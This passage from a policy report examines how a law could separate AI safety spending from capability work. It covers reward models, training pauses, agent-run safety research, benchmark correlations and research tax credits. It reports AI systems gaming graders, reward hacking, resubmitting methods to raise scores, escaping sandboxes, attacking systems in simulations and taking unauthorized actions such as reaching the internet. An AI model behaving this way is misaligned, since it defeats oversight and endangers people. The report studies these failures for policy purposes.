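3. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score.
4. The language model answers more requests, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards answers with high scores.

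In the third step, engineers fit the scores so that they predict people's choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. In the fourth step, training adjusts the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for changing too much from the starting model. Without the penalty, it tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

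Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a version of this method in 2017, well before chatbots were a business. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by having people choose, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. They were concerned about safety, because an AI system given a crude formula for its goal may satisfy the formula and still do something nobody wanted. Learning the goal from people's judgements seemed like a way to avoid that.

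In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Human graders preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. Labs have a strong commercial reason to use a technique that lets them satisfy people with a model a hundred times smaller, so they don't need a law requiring it.

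There is still a serious argument for counting instruction training as safety work. InstructGPT invented facts less often than GPT-3 and produced somewhat less abusive text. A model that can't follow instructions also can't follow an instruction to avoid harm, so most later safety training depends on this step. But people tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model rewarded for pleasing them can learn to flatter. If all training on human feedback counted, a lab would get credit both for the training that caused the flattery and for the training that removed it.

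In 2022, OpenAI presented instruction following as part of alignment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, instead counts it among the general abilities that safety work should preserve. The paper tests whether new safety training damages a model's instruction following, mathematics or college-level knowledge.

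Much of post-training now takes place in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result, such as programming problems where the code must pass a set of tests. A model may learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was applying alignment techniques at more stages of this training for its most capable models. It said it was improving reward models so that they detect unsafe behaviour, training models to be honest about what they have done, and discouraging them from exploiting weak graders. Because the same runs also teach ordinary skills, the computing bill does not show how much of a run was for safety.

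The volume of training data is no better as a guide. For comparison, Chen and colleagues cite two published models, Tülu 3, which used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Llama 2-Chat, which used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. In their own experiment, an AI agent retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. It scored 65 percent on an automated audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour, against 72 percent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples are enough to make a model safe, but it does suggest that a law rewarding the quantity of post-training would miss most of what matters for safety.

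General training from human feedback, such as teaching a model to shorten an email when asked, should therefore not count, but some parts of post-training can. Teaching a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon reduces the risk of severe harm and attracts few customers. It may even drive some away, because models that learn to refuse often turn down harmless requests too. If a lab can identify the data and training runs it used to teach such refusals, their cost should count.

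### Reliability and ordinary mistakes

Reliability work makes a system fail less often. It includes keeping servers running, getting a model to invent fewer facts, and making it behave predictably on unusual input. All of this can prevent harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it.

The best remedy for an AI mistake is often a more capable system. The four main remedies that Shah and colleagues list are more capable AI, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions with separate safety mechanisms, and releasing it in stages. If making AI more capable counts as safety work, then nearly everything a lab does counts. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes aside, partly because they expect ordinary testing to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than harm from misuse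 or from a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions.

Researchers' own labels would be too broad for a legal definition. The ten alignment failures that Chen and colleagues study include power seeking and deception, but also making claims that a source does not support and answering confidently when the model doesn't know. The last two are sensible subjects for safety research, but lawyers, doctors and programmers would also pay for a model without those faults. ETO excludes general gains in accuracy, which is a better rule for legal purposes. A separate mechanism that stops an agent in charge of a power grid from taking a dangerous action could still count as safety work.

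### Slower training and paused runs

Some of the most valuable safety decisions are decisions not to do something. A lab may delay a run, go back to an earlier version of a model, or give up an effective but risky training method. The lab mainly loses progress it would otherwise have made, and that loss doesn't appear as an expense.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some AI training in 2026. Anthropic said its pauses after the July incidents were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

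| Lab and date | What it gave up or stopped | What staff did in response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, which it threw away | Changed the environments that had encouraged reward hacking |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments, for about a month | Rebuilt the system and re-certified environments after repairs |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Training in higher-risk environments, for several weeks | Built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape |
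| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Hardened its research systems and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, for 11 days | Set agents to attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found |

Other restrictions have no end date. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because doing so may teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that, for now, labs should train frontier models without live internet access. The same post cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement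 learning run continues. Writing the documents may cost far less than leaving the run idle until they are ready.

There is good evidence that repairing faulty training environments can reduce severe harm. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave nearly as badly. Anthropic ran the test itself, and all the targets were simulated.

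Repairing training environments is mixed activity because it serves the business as well as safety. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems, including broken tasks and reward hacking, in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. Training a model on broken tasks wastes compute. A model that games its tests writes poor code, and the one Anthropic rolled back in February had started adding notes to an imaginary reviewer and too many disclaimers, which customers would also have disliked.

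Pauses are harder to express as money. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman later acknowledged that the September pause had hurt the company competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A company could value a pause at the revenue it believes it lost, but that estimate could far exceed everything else it counted as safety work. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1.25 billion every two weeks in the first half of 2026. If a company of that size claimed two weeks' revenue for a two-week pause, it would be claiming more than three times what Anthropic probably spent on safety research compute in the whole half-year. The claim would also greatly overstate the loss, since existing products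 keep selling during a pause in training.

An annual safety share has the opposite problem, because it barely changes when a lab pauses capability research. Suppose Gan's lab stops half of its capability research for two weeks and uses the chips to serve customers. Safety's share of research compute rises from 9 to 17 percent during the pause, but only from 9.1 to 9.3 percent over the year. Safety's share of all compute does not change.

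Some pauses are also repairs after a company's own failure. OpenAI stopped training in September because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and a competent company would have stopped anyway. Paying for the lost time would reward the labs with the weakest containment. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that pacing means giving labs "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. If so, a pause would be better judged by the conditions for restarting than by the number of days.

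Spending figures should probably exclude the gains a lab forgoes by pausing work, and the lab should have to disclose the pause instead. It would report what it stopped, for how long, and what conditions had to be met before it resumed. Engineering done during the pause could be assessed separately to decide whether it counts as safety work. A cap on capability research would not have to include special credit for pauses, since a lab that pauses already uses less of its allowance.

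### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

In early April 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Every team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's account shows that the move began about three months before the July incidents, although Axios reported it alongside the pauses that followed them. Anthropic was responding to more capable models and the growing use of agents inside the company.

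The 150 engineers were just under 3 percent of the headcount Anthropic reported in September. If all of them stayed for three months, they contributed about 37 years of work. How much of that was safety work depends on where they went, and Anthropic has not published a breakdown. Security engineers who protected model weights or contained agents were doing safety work. Reliability work may mostly have kept Claude available to customers, and privacy work protects people's data, which any company must do. If the engineers were split equally among the three groups and only security counts, the total is about 12 years. That is still too high, because some of the security work protected customer data.

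Delaying the features was a sacrifice, but a lab that claimed both the engineers' salaries and the value of the features they did not build would count the same labour twice. The salaries are the safer measure because payroll records can confirm them.

### Safety research by AI agents

Counting salaries works less well as AI agents take over research. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each group of five to fix one alignment failure in a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate system then scored the result on several safety tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their results and could work for up to 48 hours.

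The agents' methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, the team also collected ideas from experienced human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The humans had up to eight hours to write a single proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

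Each agent cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day, though this leaves out the chips used for training. A lab that replaced people with agents could do much more safety research and report lower spending on it. If the law counted staff time instead of spending, the agents' work would not count at all.

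Measuring compute would capture this work, but it would also count wasted effort. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A rule that counted chip-hours would count each of those reruns as safety work.

The tests are almost the only part of this system that is specific to safety. If a lab replaced them with tests of programming skill, the same agents could look for ways to make a model more capable. The cost of developing the agents should therefore not count, and neither should the cost of training the model behind them, which the lab sells to customers. The compute the agents use on a particular safety project should count on the same terms as a human researcher's, and the lab should report it separately.

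Automated research could also shift safety work towards problems that are easy to score. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that existing tests can measure, and note that their results may not extend to problems where even experts struggle to judge the answer. Those problems still need people, who are expensive, so a lab that wanted to show a lot of safety research for little money would have a reason to neglect them.

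### Clear, mixed and excluded activities

This classification suits a spending floor meant to reduce severe harm. Mixed activities should count only if a lab can separate the cost of the part that reduces such harm.

| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Clear | Few customers pay for it; debugging a product does not count |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Clear | They inform decisions on release and safeguards; reruns to raise a score do not count |
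| Red-teaming for severe harm | Clear | It finds weaknesses before attackers do; general quality testing does not count |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Clear | It adds little to the product, but needs a separate line because it grows with capability work |
| Training to refuse severely harmful requests | Clear | It brings little commercial gain, and labs can identify the data |
| Grants to independent researchers | Clear | The money leaves the company, and recipients can publish unwelcome results |
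| Safety research by AI agents | Clear | The project matters more than who carries it out; developing the agents does not count |
| Misuse classifiers | Mixed | They block serious misuse, but running costs rise with sales |
| Information security | Mixed | It contains models and protects weights, but also trade secrets and customer data |
| Training from human feedback | Mixed | It reduces some harms and makes the product usable |
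| Repair of training environments | Mixed | It prevents reward hacking and also produces better models |
| Staff moved to security, reliability and privacy | Mixed | Only part of the work concerns harm from AI |
| Training to follow ordinary instructions | Excluded | Customers already pay for it |
| General reliability | Excluded | It is hard to distinguish from capability; separate mechanisms that block dangerous actions can count |
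| Content moderation | Excluded | Customers and other laws already demand it |
| Legal advice and filings | Excluded | They document safety work; required tests count on their merits |
| Pauses and forgone methods | Excluded | They have no reliable price; labs should disclose them as events |

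## What test could separate safety work from capability work?

Officials can sort what labs do now one activity at a time, but a law also has to cover projects nobody has thought of yet, so they need a general test. They could check a project against a list, ask why the lab did it, measure what it changed, or work out how much the lab spent on it beyond ordinary business. They could also test for capability work instead, and count anything that improves capability.

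### A closed list of activities

With a closed list, the law names the activities that qualify and excludes all others. A lab then knows before starting a project whether the cost will count, and an auditor can check the claim with little knowledge of AI. The list works best for activities that are hard to mistake for anything else, such as grants to independent researchers.

The names of most research fields are much looser. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of AI models on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. It found different results for two kinds of test within adversarial robustness, the study of attempts to make a model fail. More capable models generally did better on the older kind, in which someone rewords or misspells a question to confuse the model. They did no better on jailbreak tests, in which someone tries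 to trick the model into helping with something harmful. If a list included "adversarial robustness", a lab could train a larger model, report better results on the older tests, and claim the cost as safety work.

The meaning of a name can also change. "Scalable oversight" is research on how people could supervise AI systems that outperform them. By 2024, according to Ren and colleagues, researchers increasingly used the term for giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning and for improving its mathematical ability. A law that listed the term before this change would have begun to cover mathematics training without anyone amending it.

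A closed list also leaves out useful work that comes later. Few drafters in 2022 would have thought to include detectors that monitor a lab's own AI agents. An agency could update the list every year, but it would depend on the labs to tell it what was new, and the labs would have a financial stake in the answer.

### The purpose of the work

Under a purpose test, work counts as safety work if the lab does it to reduce harm. This test works well for new kinds of research, and it can separate activities that look identical, such as a hacking evaluation run to inform a release decision and the same evaluation run to track progress.

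In recommendations published by the think tank IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe safety work by its purpose, as research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient to them. That describes a goal reasonably well but doesn't show which projects serve it.

A test that requires reducing harm to be the only purpose will exclude almost everything a company does, while one that accepts it as one purpose among several will include most post-training. Requiring it to be the "main purpose" is the obvious compromise, but a project can have two main purposes, and the people working on it may disagree about them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) predicts that regulators would find it very hard to separate safety work from capability work, partly because labs know more than regulators do and partly because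 "most research will probably be a mixture".

Stated purposes are also easy to change. Ren and colleagues describe three ways capability research can get a safety label without anyone lying. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers write grant applications to suit funders. Ren and colleagues argue that some safety papers would become ordinary capability papers if only the framing and the list of authors changed.

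A regulator could rely less on a lab's descriptions of its work and more on records made at the time, as a tax inspector would. It could check which decision the result was meant to inform, which score the team had to improve, and whether a bad result could have delayed a release. A lab can still write its records with the regulator in mind, but that is harder across hundreds of messages and project reviews than in one annual statement.

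### The measured effect

Under an effect test, work would qualify as safety work if it made models safer by more than a general improvement in capability would have, whatever the lab intended. The best-known attempt to measure this is by Ren and colleagues, who tried to determine which safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability and which measure something distinct. They called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

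Their main analysis used 26 chat models and had four steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominated because of its units.
2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the set of 12 weights that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. If z is a rescaled score and w a weight, a model's capability score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂. This single number captured 71 percent of the variation in the models' results.
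3. They ran the same models on safety benchmarks and turned the scores round where necessary, so that higher always meant safer.
4. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If five models have the same order in both rankings except that the top two have changed places, it is 0.9.

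Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68. A safety benchmark that correlates about as closely with the capability score is therefore hard to tell apart from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in scalable oversight research | 0.89 |
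| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Reading problems chosen because they fooled earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get harmful help | −0.31 |
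| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" reports that around half of safety benchmarks were closely tied to models' general ability. A lab could have raised its scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench just by training a bigger model. The compute used to train a model predicted its rank on these three about as well as its general capability score did. But a bigger model would probably have scored worse on tests of sycophancy and dangerous biological knowledge.

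Small choices in scoring could change the result. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score penalizes uncertainty as well as poor calibration. A model that is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. The second still has a worse Brier score, 0.24 against 0.09, because it is right less often.

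### Later studies

The table covers models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, so individual figures may not hold for current models. Later work supports the general warning but suggests that the correlations are too unstable to write into law.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them after dropping those with technical problems. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse.

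In one question from BBQ, one of the bias benchmarks, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues found that this accuracy figure is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

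They also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often disagreed about which models were best. For benchmarks graded by another language model, the grading method predicted agreement better than the subject did. The benchmarks may still be sound, because a concept like bias may have several independent parts. But a regulator couldn't take a gain on one bias benchmark as evidence that a model was less biased in general.

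Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found an even more fragile result in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a study of four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each as safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation between R-Judge scores and a general knowledge test was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when the score was the share of safe records that the model correctly cleared. With only the first nine models in the study, the correlation under the second scoring rule had been 0.85. If a law used 0.40 as its limit, the same benchmark could pass or fail depending on the scoring rule and the choice of models.

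R-Judge's official score has a different problem. A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets 0.69, better than five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm but fails through incompetence looks safe.

Some work does have an effect on safety that is distinct from general capability. Wang and colleagues found that models from different companies differed in safety even when their scores on general knowledge tests were similar, although they don't claim to know the cause. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general progress would predict. The difficulty is measuring this distinct effect reliably enough to tie money to it.

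### Judging benchmarks and judging budgets

Ren and colleagues' method can help a regulator decide which benchmarks to accept as evidence. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability, and a law could require this of any benchmark a lab cites. A lab that cited a higher TruthfulQA score would then have to show that the gain was larger than greater capability alone would have produced.

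But the method can't classify a budget. The paper's correlations, which it prints as percentages, only describe how similarly two lists rank a set of finished models. MT-Bench's 79 percent doesn't mean that 79 percent of the money spent on improving it goes to capability. The figure would be the same no matter how much a particular project had cost.

The correlations also don't establish what caused the scores. Companies that can afford the largest models can probably afford more safety training too, so some of the correlation between capability and safety scores may come from safety work. A measure can also be useful for comparing two versions of the same model even if it is useless for comparing different models. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work this way, though they warn that researchers tend to stop limiting a benchmark to such comparisons once it becomes popular.

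To judge a project by its effect, a lab would have to train a model with and without the new method, then compare the two versions' safety and general ability. Chen and colleagues did something like this with their automated researchers, but they rejected only methods that damaged general ability. A legal test would also have to catch methods that improved it. Such a comparison is practical for small experiments, but no lab will train a frontier model twice for an audit.

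Much safety work would produce no results to compare. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. A failed experiment has no effect on any model, though it may save other researchers from repeating it. Some effects also take years to appear, as they did with training from human feedback.

### The incremental cost

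Much of a lab's work serves both safety and commercial purposes. An incremental cost test counts only what the lab spends on that work beyond what it would have spent for commercial reasons. If a lab spends $20 million on protecting its model weights and would have spent $15 million just to protect its trade secrets, $5 million counts.

The test works best when the safety measure is a separate addition that customers wouldn't pay for. A lab concerned only with profit might do little monitoring of its own agents, so most of the cost of monitoring would count. The test can also credit a lab for choosing a safer but more expensive way of working, which a list of activities would probably miss. AI Futures Project imagines labs agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but a tenth as efficient. Nine tenths of the compute in such a training run would be an incremental cost of safety.

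The same example shows how easily a lab could abuse the test, since one that was simply slow to adopt a better algorithm could claim that it had held back for safety. Nobody can observe what the lab would have spent otherwise, and the lab, which has the best information, also has a reason to give a low figure. Emissions accounting has a related problem with additionality, which compares emissions with what they would have been if nobody had paid for the reduction.

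The result also depends on the market. If business customers start to demand protection against jailbreaks, a lab's commercial spending on it rises and its incremental cost falls, perhaps to zero, even though the engineers do the same work. That is sensible for a tax credit, since the state has no reason to pay for something customers already buy. It makes less sense for a published measure of how much safety work a lab does, because the measure would fall as customers demanded more safety.

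### Counting any capability gain as capability work

Larsen and Dean start from the other side. In their November 2026 plan, capability compute is any compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. The main examples they give are:

- experiments to improve algorithms and data
- generating or filtering data
- training more capable models
- running models inside the company in support of any of these

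They want such a strict rule because they want to slow capability research. They would cap it at, for example, 15 percent of a lab's compute, which they estimate would delay runaway AI self-improvement by about a year. The cap fails if a lab can do the same research under another label. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. But they think the exact wording matters little as long as labs can't get large capability gains from compute outside the cap.

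Their wording is less strict elsewhere. Research outside the capability category may have "minimal" effects on capability, and internal safety work must not have "significant" ones. A project with a small effect on capability would therefore be capability work under the main definition but possibly not under the others. The list of examples has a similar problem. A lab that removes texts about nerve agents from its training data is filtering data, which is on the list, but this filtering makes the model less capable.

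One objection is that the rule penalizes useful mixed research. If most safety research has some effect on capability, as AI Futures Project expects, almost all of it would fall under the cap. Labs would have reason to prefer safety projects that could never improve a product, and some of those would be irrelevant to the models people use. Anthropic's rule for its own estimate is milder, because a project that mainly helped safety could qualify as safety work under it but not under Larsen and Dean's.

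In the August plan, AI Futures Project considers a lab that puts 70 percent of its compute into serving customers, 25 percent into safety research and 5 percent into capability research. It assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as putting another 5 percent of compute into capability research would. This figure is a model input that nobody has measured. If it is roughly right, ignoring the spillover would miss half of the lab's capability progress, while counting all 25 percent as capability work would overstate the spillover by a factor of five.

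The strict rule is therefore defensible for a cap, provided it ignores trivial effects, because the hidden progress could defeat much of the cap's purpose. It would be a poor rule for a spending floor or a tax credit, because it would disqualify most of the research the law was supposed to encourage and leave labs looking for harmless projects to fill the quota.

AI Futures Project tries to avoid having to separate safety work from capability work in its own proposed spending floor. A lab could count research toward the minimum if it published the results and, with limited exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. The floor would start at around 5 percent, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if all of it went to capability research, and rise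 later if the arrangement worked.

Publication removes a company's advantage from cheating, but a published capability advance can still speed up the whole industry. A publication test also discourages some of the most relevant safety work, because labs would not want to run experiments on their newest models if publishing the results revealed how those models were built. AI Futures Project recognises this problem and offers an alternative, in which auditors check that research is meant for safety and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights. The floor would then go up or down with those gains. This combines the purpose test with the effect test, but it requires auditors to make the judgements that publication was supposed to avoid.

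### One project under five tests

Suppose a lab wants its programming agent to state, at the end of each task, what it failed to do and where it took a shortcut. The lab spends $2 million on building tasks with known faults and checking the agent's reports against those faults, and $8 million on training. This would help overseers catch an agent that cheats, and the agent would no longer tell customers that broken code works.

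| Test | Amount that counts as safety work | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | $10 million or nothing | Whether the list includes training for honesty |
| Purpose | $10 million or nothing | Whether the main reason was oversight or customer complaints |
| Measured effect | $10 million or nothing | Whether reporting improves by more than general ability explains |
| Incremental cost | $4 million, if the lab would have spent $6 million anyway | What the lab would have done for its customers |
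| Reversed definition | Nothing, or $2 million | Whether checking the reports counts separately from training |

The closed list gives the quickest answer, but also the most arbitrary. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors named honesty among the subjects they wanted labs to fund, so the whole project would count as safety work under a list based on their paper. None of it would count if the list named only refusal training, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities.

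For the effect test, counting hidden failures is a natural choice but would mislead the lab, because the count mixes the agent's honesty with its skill, much as the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Suppose the agent fails 40 of 100 tasks and admits to 10 of those failures, leaving 30 hidden. The lab then replaces it with a more capable agent that fails only 20 tasks and admits to 5. Hidden failures have fallen from 30 to 15, even though both agents admit to a quarter of their failures.

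The share of failures that the agent reports is a better measure, but an agent could score 100 percent by reporting failure on every task, so the lab would also have to count false alarms. If training raised the number of failures reported from 10 out of 40 to 30 out of 40, with few false alarms and no change in how many tasks the agent completed, the project would pass easily.

In practice the agent might well complete more tasks, because an agent that can recognise its mistakes can often fix them. Under the reversed definition, that gain would make the training count as capability work, however honest the agent had become. The $2 million for checking reports might not count as capability work, but only if the lab didn't use the results to improve the next model's programming.

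The verdict can also change after the lab has spent the money. A year later, another team at the lab might use the error reports as training data to build a much better programming agent. The project's original purpose wouldn't change, and neither would its incremental cost if the lab had estimated it honestly. But a regulator who judged the project by its effects would have to decide whether to reopen an old return, and a lab under a cap would already have used the compute.

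## What do research tax credits show about definitions?

US tax law deals with changes of use, at least for software. Under *§ 1.41-4 Qualified research* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, software that a company writes for its own administration has to pass a stricter test than software it sells. The classification depends on what the company intended when development began. If the company later decides to sell the program, the original classification stands, and the improvements it makes for the sale are classified separately.

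These rules come from the US research tax credit. Governments offer such credits because a company that pays for a discovery often captures only part of the benefit, so it may do less research than would be good for society. The same argument applies to safety work. Companies have had a long time to exploit the definition of research, and by the mid-1980s economists were writing about companies relabelling other spending as research to claim tax incentives.

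### Five criteria and four tests

Governments needed a definition of research for their statistics as well as for their tax laws. OECD's *Glossary, annexes and complementary material* describes research and development as creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or devises new applications for it. To decide whether an activity fits, statisticians use the five criteria in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The activity must be:

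- novel, meaning that it aims at new findings
- creative, meaning that it rests on ideas that aren't obvious
- uncertain in its outcome
- systematic, meaning that someone plans it and keeps records
- transferable or reproducible, so that other people can use or repeat the result

The definition has hardly changed between editions of the manual, perhaps partly because the criteria describe how people work and don't name any subjects. An experiment with an uncertain outcome is the same thing in any field, while the meaning of a term such as "scalable oversight" can change within a few years.

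A company has little to gain from exaggerating in a statistical survey. A tax credit gives it a reason to, so tax law needs conditions that an inspector can check. Section 41 of the US tax code sets the credit at 20 percent of the amount by which a company's qualifying research spending exceeds a base amount, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Credit for increasing research activities*. The IRS, the US tax authority, divides the definition into four tests, and the company has to establish that its work passes all of them:

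1. The spending is of a kind that tax law treats as research expenses.
2. The company is trying to discover technological information.
3. It intends to use the information in a new or improved "business component", such as a product, process or piece of software.
4. Substantially all of the activities are part of a process of experimentation.

Under the second test, the company must be trying to remove an uncertainty. Uncertainty exists if the information available to the company does not establish whether it can make the improvement, by what method, or with what design. The fourth test requires the company to identify that uncertainty and one or more ways of resolving it, and to evaluate those ways by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error. The research doesn't have to succeed.

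Two examples in the regulation show that whether work qualifies can depend on the process. In each, a company needs software to spread incoming requests across several web servers. The first company picks a standard method, sending requests to each server in turn, without testing anything else, and its work does not qualify. The second finds that existing methods can't handle its traffic, so it designs and tests several new ones, and its work qualifies. The two programs have the same purpose, so a test of purpose alone would not separate them.

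To qualify for the credit, research only has to address something the company itself is uncertain about. An earlier proposal would have required research to go beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals in the field, as Tax Notes' *Proposed Regs on Research Credit Issued* reported, but the current regulation does not. An AI lab can therefore claim the credit for rediscovering something a competitor has kept secret. The same rule is sensible for safety work, because a lab that can't see its competitors' safeguards still has to develop its own.

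### Projects that only partly qualify

Tax law has three ways of handling projects in which only some of the work qualifies. The first is to round up. If "substantially all" of the research activities are part of a process of experimentation, the rest count too, provided they meet some basic conditions and aren't on the list of excluded activities. "Substantially all" means at least 80 percent, usually measured by cost. In one of the regulation's examples, a car maker redesigns the hood of a car to save fuel, and 85 percent of its activities are part of a process of experimentation, so the other 15 percent can count as well. Under a similar rule in the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *26 USC 41*, all of an employee's work during the year counts if substantially all of it is qualifying research, or the direct supervision or support of such research.

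Counting a project in full once 80 percent of it qualifies can overstate the qualifying work by at most a quarter. If every safety project at Gan's hypothetical lab included the maximum 20 percent of other work, the lab's reported safety share would rise from 5 percent to 6.25 percent. That error is small compared with what the lab could gain by relabelling a large training run, and the rule spares auditors from arguing about every hour on a safety researcher's timesheet.

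The second method, the "shrinking-back" rule, applies when a project falls short of 80 percent. The company applies the tests again to the most significant part of the product, then to smaller parts, until one passes or none is left. A motorcycle engine as a whole may fail while its new carburettor passes. Suppose that in the $10 million project to make a programming agent admit its failures, only the $2 million spent on checking the agent's reports reduced harm. The project as a whole would fail, but the lab could still claim the $2 million.

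The third method is a fixed fraction, which the regulation uses for software that serves both a company's administration and outsiders such as its customers. The company first separates any part that serves only outsiders. It can count a quarter of the research cost of the rest if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10 percent of that remaining software's use. It can estimate their share from processing time or the amount of data transferred, for example.

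A fixed fraction would save officials from examining every post-training run, but it would be far too generous at a frontier lab. If Larsen and Dean's example lab could present all its capability research as mixed and count a quarter of it, its safety share would rise from 4 to 20 percent with no change in the work. Shrinking back is the better model because the lab has to identify the part of the research that reduces harm.

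### What tax law leaves out

Some activities never qualify for the US credit, even if they involve uncertainty. They include:

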